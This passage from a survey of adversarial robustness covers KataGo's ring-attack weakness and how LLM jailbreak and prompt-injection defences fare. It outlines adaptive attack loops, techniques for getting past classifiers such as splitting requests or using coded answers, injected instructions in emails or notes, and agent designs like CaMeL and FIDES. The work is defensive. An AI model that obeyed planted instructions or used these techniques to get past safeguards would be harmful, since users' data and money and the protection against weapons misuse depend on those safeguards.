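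In their summary of this defence, Tseng and colleagues say that retraining raised the attacker's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. They don't say how many visits KataGo had in those games. The 92% probably describes the attacker with the oblong rings playing against KataGo with less search, because that attacker used about the same amount of computing and wins less often when KataGo has more visits.

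### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions covered only attacks that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues' second defence automated the search for new ones through iterated adversarial training, in which attacker and defender take turns learning. They started with the KataGo network of 2022 and the original ring attacker. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against a fixed copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it wouldn't forget how to play ordinary Go. The attacker then trained against the improved defender.

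Within each round, the defender was soon winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on. It also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But the final attacker, trained after the defender's last round, won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

All the attackers in the series captured rings, but the rings varied in size, position and especially the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because someone who can stop one ring attack can stop nearly all of them. The network seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle.

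The final attacker had followed the defender through every round, which might have given it an advantage. The researchers therefore trained a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders, starting from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. The new attacker developed its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% as much computing as the defender. At 4,096 visits, it won only 4%. Another new attacker, which starts its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

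The defence also made KataGo somewhat worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the network that had been through nine rounds of the defence. The defended network was still clearly superhuman, but it had lost some ordinary strength in exchange for robustness, a trade-off that Go was in theory supposed to avoid.

### A different kind of network

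The third defence tested Wu's suggestion that a convolutional network like KataGo's might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which then fails on large groups. Each layer of such a network mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Information passed from stone to stone could, for example, travel all the way round a ring and be counted twice.

A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained one with 16 layers entirely through self-play. With 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. But a retrained ring attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which normally loses to amateurs and had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

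The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board where Black is winning and White has a vulnerable ring. With 512 visits, the transformer on average gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, White's chance dropped to 1.7%, which was about right. The board is small and the two positions are almost identical, so the error seems to come from the ring itself. With 2,048 visits, the transformer evaluated the original position correctly too.

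Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a mixture of the two designs. Their network, ResTNet, repeats two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block. They compared it with a purely convolutional network of the same depth, training both on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of the games, while ResTNet lost 23.91%. ResTNet was also stronger in ordinary play.

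This shows that design matters, but the attacker never trained against ResTNet. The vision transformer had also lost few games to the original attacker before a retrained one beat it. ResTNet also still evaluated rings poorly. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. A network that answered 0 everywhere, favouring neither player, would have an error of 1. ResTNet therefore avoided the convolutional network's confident mistakes, but its predictions were on average no better than answering 0 everywhere.

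KataGo has since added support for transformers, so this question now matters for the program people actually use. Answering it would require training a new attacker.

### What it costs to find an attack

In Go, the attacker may make any legal move, so there is no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on changes to an image. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness partly by the smallest amount of computing needed to train a successful attacker. If the defender should win at least a share p of its games, an attacker succeeds by winning a share of 1 − p or more. The attacker may not use more computing per move than the defender.

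As with robust accuracy, experiments can give only an upper limit on this amount. When p is one half, the amount is also no more than the defender used in training, because anyone who uses that much can train an equally good player and expect to win half the games. An attacker who can copy the defender's weights can do the same without any training, so the measure is useful only when the weights are secret or the attacker agrees not to use them.

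The next table gives the compute used in GPU-days. One GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, an older type of graphics processor. An attacker's total includes the compute used for any earlier attacker it was built from.

| Network under attack | Cost of the network | Total cost of the attacker | Cost of the attacker's last training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 33,482 | 4,476 (13%) | 1,098 |
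| KataGo, December 2023, gift attack | 33,482 | 1,865 (6%) | 1,697 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 (9%) | 293 |
| After nine rounds, final attacker | 28,296 | 7,337 (26%) | 1,005 |
| After nine rounds, fresh attacker | 28,296 | 1,401 (5%) | 1,237 |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 (467%) | 409 |

The percentages depend heavily on whether the original attacker's training is counted. Someone who already had the 2023 ring attacker could defeat the May 2024 KataGo with 293 GPU-days of compute, less than 1% of what was used to train that network. The attack on the vision transformer seems to require a lot of compute only because the total includes the original attacker. The attack's last training run used less compute than training the transformer did.

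Most of KataGo's training compute went into learning to play Go, and only a little into defence. In the nine-round experiment, all the defender's training took 282 GPU-days, while the attackers' took 5,114, or 18 times as much. Learning to stop a known attack therefore takes much less compute than finding a new one. The defender still lost because its network was fixed after those rounds, and the attacker needed just one more success.

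The defences did make some attacks harder. The two new attackers trained against the network from the ninth round stalled at a win rate of a few percent at 4,096 visits, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended network almost every time. Quadrupling the defender's visits in training also slightly more than quadrupled the compute needed to attack it. At low visits, though, the defence seems to have achieved little. The fresh attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network.

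A stalled attacker is also weak evidence that a defence will hold. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against a lot of search. The network that stopped the two newcomers at 4,096 visits still lost often to the final attacker in the series, even with far more search.

Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, and they suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate them. They also suggest defences that keep updating while attackers probe them, which would remove the attacker's advantage of moving last. Developers of language models face a similar choice between these two approaches.

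### Competing explanations

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same strength and the same errors of judgement. If it misjudges rings as always safe, neither side attacks one, and training never corrects the error. This would explain why several other programs trained in much the same way, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, also lose to ring attacks. In the transformer, the weakness appeared early in training and didn't fade as the program got stronger.

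The results of Ju and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. Their convolutional network learned from human games, with no self-play, and still lost 70% of its games from positions with a ring. Perhaps fights over large rings are so rare, in human games as well, that no ordinary collection of games contains enough examples. But a lack of examples can't fully explain the weakness either, because the defended versions of KataGo were trained on many ring attacks and then failed against slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues accept that the cause could lie in deep learning more generally.

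A reader of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, proposed another explanation for the gift attack and for the fresh attacker's success against the ninth-round network. On this view, the attackers keep the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect, and the search never explores the moves leading to it because the network rates them so low. Both attacks do lose most of their power when KataGo searches more, which fits this explanation. KataGo's developer replied that the fresh attacker was still capturing rings. The distance to the disaster may explain how much search KataGo needs to detect its error, but the test with one swapped stone suggests that the network also misevaluates rings themselves.

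Examining the network's internals has produced one clue so far. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break it. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (separate streams of numbers within a layer) differed sharply. Adversarial training had changed the network's response to the ring in much the same channels. This indicates where to look, but not what the channels compute or why they respond wrongly, and no later study seems to have followed it up.

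Training against a varied population of opponents would test the self-play explanation more directly. Such methods have produced strong programs for the video game StarCraft, and both research teams recommend trying them on Go. If a program trained this way learned to protect its rings without ever seeing a ring attacker, self-play would be the likely cause. If it still lost its rings, the cause would have to be how networks learn from examples.

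## Language models: trained safeguards under adaptive testing

Developers of language models, like KataGo's developer, train their systems on known attacks, and new attacks have often got past these defences too. Attackers have more freedom than in Go because they can write anything. A few recent safeguards have resisted attacks for much longer, although persistent testers have found ways past some of them.

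### How developers train and test their defences

A developer can train a language model to resist attacks, or use a second model to block suspicious inputs or outputs. Both approaches need examples of attacks, which developers collect from earlier research and from red teamers, people who test a system by trying to break it. Developers also generate attacks using simple rules, optimisation or another language model. StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, all train the model on generated attacks.

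The easiest test to run is a static one, which tries a stored list of known attacks against the model. Prompt injection is harder to test this way, because the test must give an agent a task and something it could damage. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a simulated environment with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The agent handles email and calendars, a bank account, travel bookings and a team's chat messages. In a typical case, the user asks for a summary of unread emails, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send the calendar to an outside server.

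*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo checks what has changed in the simulated environment after a run, such as whether an email was sent. This means a second language model doesn't have to judge whether the attack worked. AgentDojo also records whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing. It comes with a fixed set of attacks, which its designers called relatively simple. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that a newer environment, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties. This makes it harder for a defence to score well by ignoring every instruction that doesn't come from the user.

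### Twelve defences attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original papers. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had earlier broken many defences for image classifiers.

The attacks all work in a loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close the system came to doing what the attacker wants, and uses the most promising attempts to propose better ones. In the search attack, one language model writes the proposals and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the system. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model also updates its weights, so its proposals improve as the attack goes on. The team used a gradient attack against only one defence, because gradient attacks are still unreliable on text. The fourth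 method was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Extra wording tells the model which text to follow or what to refuse | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching 95% or more, RPO 98% |
| Training | The model learns from generated attacks | StruQ and Circuit Breakers 100%, Meta SecAlign 96% |
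| Detectors | A separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret knowledge | The system runs a check that the attacker presumably doesn't know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel bypassed in every trial |

Meta SecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Against MELON, the adaptive search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew the paper and code, so keeping the method secret helped a little.

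Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures are not comparable across defences, because they tested each one on the benchmark its designers had used. The attackers' goals also differed in seriousness, and against StruQ they only had to make the model output a set phrase. The attackers had large computing budgets because the aim was to find out whether they could break each defence, not how much work it took.

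Their detailed results on 80 AgentDojo cases give some idea of how much work the search took. The last column gives the median number of attempts among the cases where the search succeeded.

| Model and added defence | User tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of search | Attempts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign, none | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
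| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the first two rows show the effect of its training. The training stopped most of the fixed attacks but only raised the number of attempts the search needed from 14 to 37, which is a small obstacle for an automated attacker who can practise on a copy of the model. PIGuard gave the best protection of any detector, but it blocked so much harmless text that Gemini completed only a little over half as many tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

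The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with six of the seven defences tried on it. The researchers believe they could break GPT-5 Mini more often by running many searches in parallel, but they haven't shown it.

### People against automated attackers

The team could compare the search with the competitors in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore about as good as a skilled individual, and the crowd's advantage probably came from its size and variety.

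The competition is a poor guide to how much each defence helped. On one version of Gemini, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without the Protect AI detector and 32.5% with it. A detector can only block text, so it can't have raised the success rate of the same submissions. The competitors must have submitted different or better attacks when the detector was in place.

By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, did better than people at prompt injection. GPT-Red is a language model that learns to carry out these attacks by trying them on other models. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't seen in training, while human red teamers succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI ran this test itself, on one of its older models. Training GPT-Red took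 as much computing as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind, so few outside testers could build an equivalent.

### Generating new attacks during training

Nasr and colleagues think training on pre-computed attacks fails for the same reason it did with images. A fixed set covers only a small part of what an attacker could write, and the model learns to recognise that part. With images, training gave real robustness only when it kept computing new attacks on the current model.

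OpenAI's method comes closer to this. It trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded for successful attacks, and a defender is rewarded for resisting them while still finishing its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training its released models since GPT-5.3. The newest model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model fails a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 did on OpenAI's hardest benchmark of that type.

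An outside benchmark shows almost no such gain. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for indirect injections, which are attacks hidden in material that the agent reads while it works. Given 15 attempts, attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own tests also found higher success rates for indirect injections.

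This resembles the outcome of KataGo's nine rounds of adversarial training. But OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the comparison doesn't show how either model would have done without that training. Also, the figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence for a trained safeguard concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were not among the twelve defences in the re-test. They are meant to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) begin with a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. It might permit questions about common medicines and forbid questions about buying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then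 writes many questions and answers on both permitted and forbidden subjects. Other programs translate and rephrase these or disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks.

Two classifiers are trained on this material. One checks what the user writes. The other estimates, after each word or part of a word the model produces, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

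The researchers consider the main threat to be a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong, so an occasional successful jailbreak is of limited use. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in a prototype and offered up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their reports contained answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

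Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. On 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The jailbreak test was static, although some of its attacks were designed to get past classifiers.

A public demonstration in February 2025 gave attackers a chance to adapt. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real weapon maker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also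 left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have updated them.

### A cheaper and possibly stronger successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses in the earlier system. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces and scatter them through harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent on its own. The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This increased the safeguard's computation by 50%, so they added a first stage that uses less computation and sends only suspicious conversations to the full classifier.

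In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum, with learned weights, of numbers the guarded model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. About 5.5% of conversations go on to the second stage, and the final score combines the scores from both stages. Cunningham and colleagues tested each system with paid red teamers. They counted a weakness as high-risk if an attack got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

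| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. The gain in robustness is less certain, because red teamers made far fewer attempts on the final system. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The paid programme had also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts working outside the programme later found some, with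 a lot of effort and automated tools.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developed an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took about 660,000 queries, nearly as many as all the red teamers had sent to the earlier system, but cost only about $330. It raised the average score on a set of harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%, and further prompting raised it to 68%. It also worked on questions not used to develop it. Thousands of hours of unsuccessful human red teaming had therefore not ruled out a cheap automated attack.

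### Test results from the second half of 2026

Many of the published figures come from system cards, the safety documents that developers release with their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, includes results on Gray Swan's benchmark for Anthropic's models and rival ones. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

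Two organisations that don't build the models have published rankings. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how the non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker, and says it funds the tracker itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the tracker's first results.

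| Test | Published by | Attacks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, within 15 attempts | Anthropic | Fixed set from Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%, GPT-5.6 Luna 43.9% |
| Direct prompt injection, single attempts | OpenAI | By GPT-Red, which learned by attacking OpenAI's models | GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks | FAR.AI | 1,500 combinations, not adapted to the model's replies | None for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 448 for Grok 4.5 |
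| Prompt injection, within 15 attacks | Gray Swan | 15 different attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard that any released model should meet. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately left out attackers who change their approach after a refusal and try again. GPT-5.6 Sol passed, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that researchers have since found a universal jailbreak that made it help with cyberattacks. The same article says an alleged, narrower jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the other model that passed, led the US government to shut down access to the model a few days after its launch.

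Safeguards can fail much more often when an attacker persists. In May 2026, Cisco published tests of 15 models using single requests and longer conversations in which the attacker adapted to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the attack success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three Amazon models did better in the longer conversations, so the ranking of the models also changed. Cisco tested the models without the extra safeguards that a company might add. Gray Swan likewise found in its tracker that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

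Repeating an attack on an agent helps the attacker less than one might expect. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure is 20%. Some scenarios must therefore be much easier to attack than others. An earlier test of Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer with a graphical interface shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded and that the figure rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, so the attacks still failed in more than a fifth of cases.

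Extra safeguards around the model also help. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts without them and 2.09% with them. In Anthropic's own browser test of Opus 5, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with them. If the scenarios were a random sample of such attacks, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Even a random sample would provide little evidence about how the safeguards perform against an attacker who studies them first.

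*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, March 2026) reports the results of a competition in which 464 participants attacked agents running on 13 leading models. They made more than 272,000 attempts, and at least one succeeded against each model.

### What a higher cost is worth

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Xander Davies of UK AISI says that his team has broken every system it tested, but that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. He attributes the increase to developers' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were hardly more resistant. Whether seven hours is enough protection depends on what the attacker wants and what alternatives they have.

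A partial defence can be very valuable against someone seeking a model's help to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues describe such a project as a chain of steps, each requiring a detailed answer. Their most successful red teamer got such answers to six of ten questions. Someone with a 60% chance at each of ten independent steps would get through all ten only 0.6% of the time. But the steps may not be independent, and a universal jailbreak removes the obstacle at every step. Once one person finds it, others can copy it until the developer notices.

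Getting past a safeguard can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions in the format that two of the known jailbreaks require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who can't check the answers would often be misled, although another jailbreak might reduce accuracy less.

Developers can also easily spot and close an account that sends hundreds of thousands of queries and repeatedly sets off the classifiers. Anthropic describes this kind of monitoring as part of the defence. The $330 that UK AISI spent therefore probably understates what the attack would cost a criminal, who would need many accounts and might lose them. Developers cannot monitor an attacker who runs an open model on his own computer.

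Competing models limit the value of any one safeguard. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while more than $14,200 of searching found none on the two models that resisted. An attacker would use whichever capable model is cheapest to jailbreak. A strong safeguard is therefore most useful on a model that can give help unavailable from models with weaker safeguards.

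With prompt injection, an attacker can target many agents at once by hiding an instruction in a single web page. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, but if a million agents read a page with an equally effective instruction, about 2,000 would follow it. The developer could block that text after the first reports, but some agents might already have sent away passwords or money by then.

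After 6,000 attempts to attack one AI assistant had failed, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) still advised against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, though he accepts that training has made injections much harder. A developer who follows this advice has to restrict what the agent can do, regardless of any instructions in the text it reads.

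## AI agents: designs that limit what hostile text can do

A developer can assume that hostile text will sometimes deceive a language model, and build the rest of the agent so that a deceived model can do little harm. The guiding principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. Untrusted text is anything an outsider could have written, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. Ordinary software enforces the limit, using rules that the text cannot change.

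### One request, two models and an interpreter

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) retells the paper's main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Anyone else who can edit the notes may have added instructions to them. An ordinary agent reads the request and the notes as one stream of text, and may follow instructions in either.

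CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The planner receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools, so it can only return text. The planner never receives that text and refers to it only by a name, such as "address". An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each action.

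| Step in the program | Carried out by | Where the result comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the notes of the last meeting | Notes tool | The notes |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The notes |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The notes |
| Fetch the document with that name | Storage tool | The file storage and the notes |
| Send the document to the address | Email tool, after a policy check | – |

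Suppose the policy allows an email if the recipient is in the user's address book, and otherwise requires the user's approval. An attacker who can edit the notes might try three things:

- He adds an instruction to delete the user's files. The program has no step that deletes anything and the quarantined model has no tools, so the files are safe.
- He replaces Bob's address with his own. The quarantined model returns the false address, but it isn't in the address book, so the email can't go out unless the user approves it.
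- He writes that Bob asked for the list of salaries. The quarantined model returns the name of that list, and the program sends it to Bob. Bob is in the address book, so the policy allows it.

A stricter policy could stop the third attack by requiring that the recipient already have permission to read the document. But people often email a document because the recipient doesn't have it yet, so the agent would have to ask for approval much more often.

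Willison (2023) proposed the division into two models two years before CaMeL, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. His version kept no record of where values came from, so the attacker's false address would have worked. Willison says he learned of this flaw from the CaMeL paper.

### What the design guarantees

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish control flow integrity from data flow security. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which actions can happen, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted text can't corrupt the values used in those actions and conditions. Keeping the planner away from untrusted text guarantees control flow integrity, whatever the attacker writes. Data flow security depends on the policies, and a policy that allows too much gives no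 protection.

Even control flow integrity holds only if the user's own request is free of hostile text and the tools and interpreter work correctly. The request may contain hostile text if the user has pasted in something from a web page.

The design does not ensure that what the agent writes is true. If the user asks for a summary of an email, hostile text in the email can make the summary false. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, note that CaMeL's designers explicitly left such attacks out of scope.

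Information can also leak without an agent sending it anywhere. Suppose a program reads a confidential file and then loads a public web page, but hostile text makes it crash before loading the page if the file contains a certain name. The page's owner can then tell from the missing visit that the name is there. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one of them through errors triggered by the attacker. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's error handling and loose treatment of data types make firm guarantees about information flow difficult, and proposes a special-purpose language with simple conditions and bounded loops instead.

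In its designers' own tests, as reported by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's simulated tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Model providers charge for these units of text, so CaMeL cost nearly three times as much to run.

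AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and trained defences that did well against them later failed against adaptive attackers. Adaptive attacks are less of a concern for control flow integrity, because rewording the hostile text can't add a step to a program that the planner has already written. They are still a concern for the policies, because an adaptive attacker would look for harmful values that the policies allow.

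### Simpler patterns and the tasks they rule out

CaMeL is the most elaborate of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six give up some usefulness, because the researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | Tasks it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
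| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results | Summarising a file, or anything not on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned email or the target of a planned search | Choosing a tool in light of an earlier result |
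| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Work that needs several documents at once, such as finding contradictions between contracts |
| Two models | A planner with tools never sees the text that a model without tools reads | Supply false values | Following instructions in an email, even ones the user wants followed |
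| Program written in advance | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Supply false values | Work whose steps the planner can't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has turned it into, say, a database query | Distort the query, if the user pasted the text in | Answers that depend on details of the original wording |

The researchers illustrate the differences with an assistant that organises files. If its plan consists only of finding and moving files, hostile text in one file could still make it search for sensitive documents and copy them to a public drive. With map-reduce, a hostile file can at worst end up in the wrong folder. In another example, an agent answers questions from a database by writing code that processes the results, so that no model reads them. The agent can then no longer check whether the results answer the question.

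### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and checks them before the system releases the data or acts on it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on this principle at Microsoft. Each piece of data gets one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.

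Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that needs no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the people who may read its reply are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. The same rule stops an attacker who tries to have the sales figures sent to himself.

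FIDES uses two basic policies. An action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted text has influenced it, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. The developer can apply these policies separately or together, and can relax them for particular arguments. For example, the developer can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source but allow its text to come from a web search.

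Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner works step by step. It receives trusted results directly, but gets only variable names in place of untrusted ones. It can read an untrusted text if necessary, but its later decisions then count as untrusted and the policies block many of its tools. It can also query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the latest emails, the planner can query whether there is such a request and allow only yes or no as an answer. The policy may accept this answer because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. An attacker could still cause a false yes, which would create an unwanted calendar entry.

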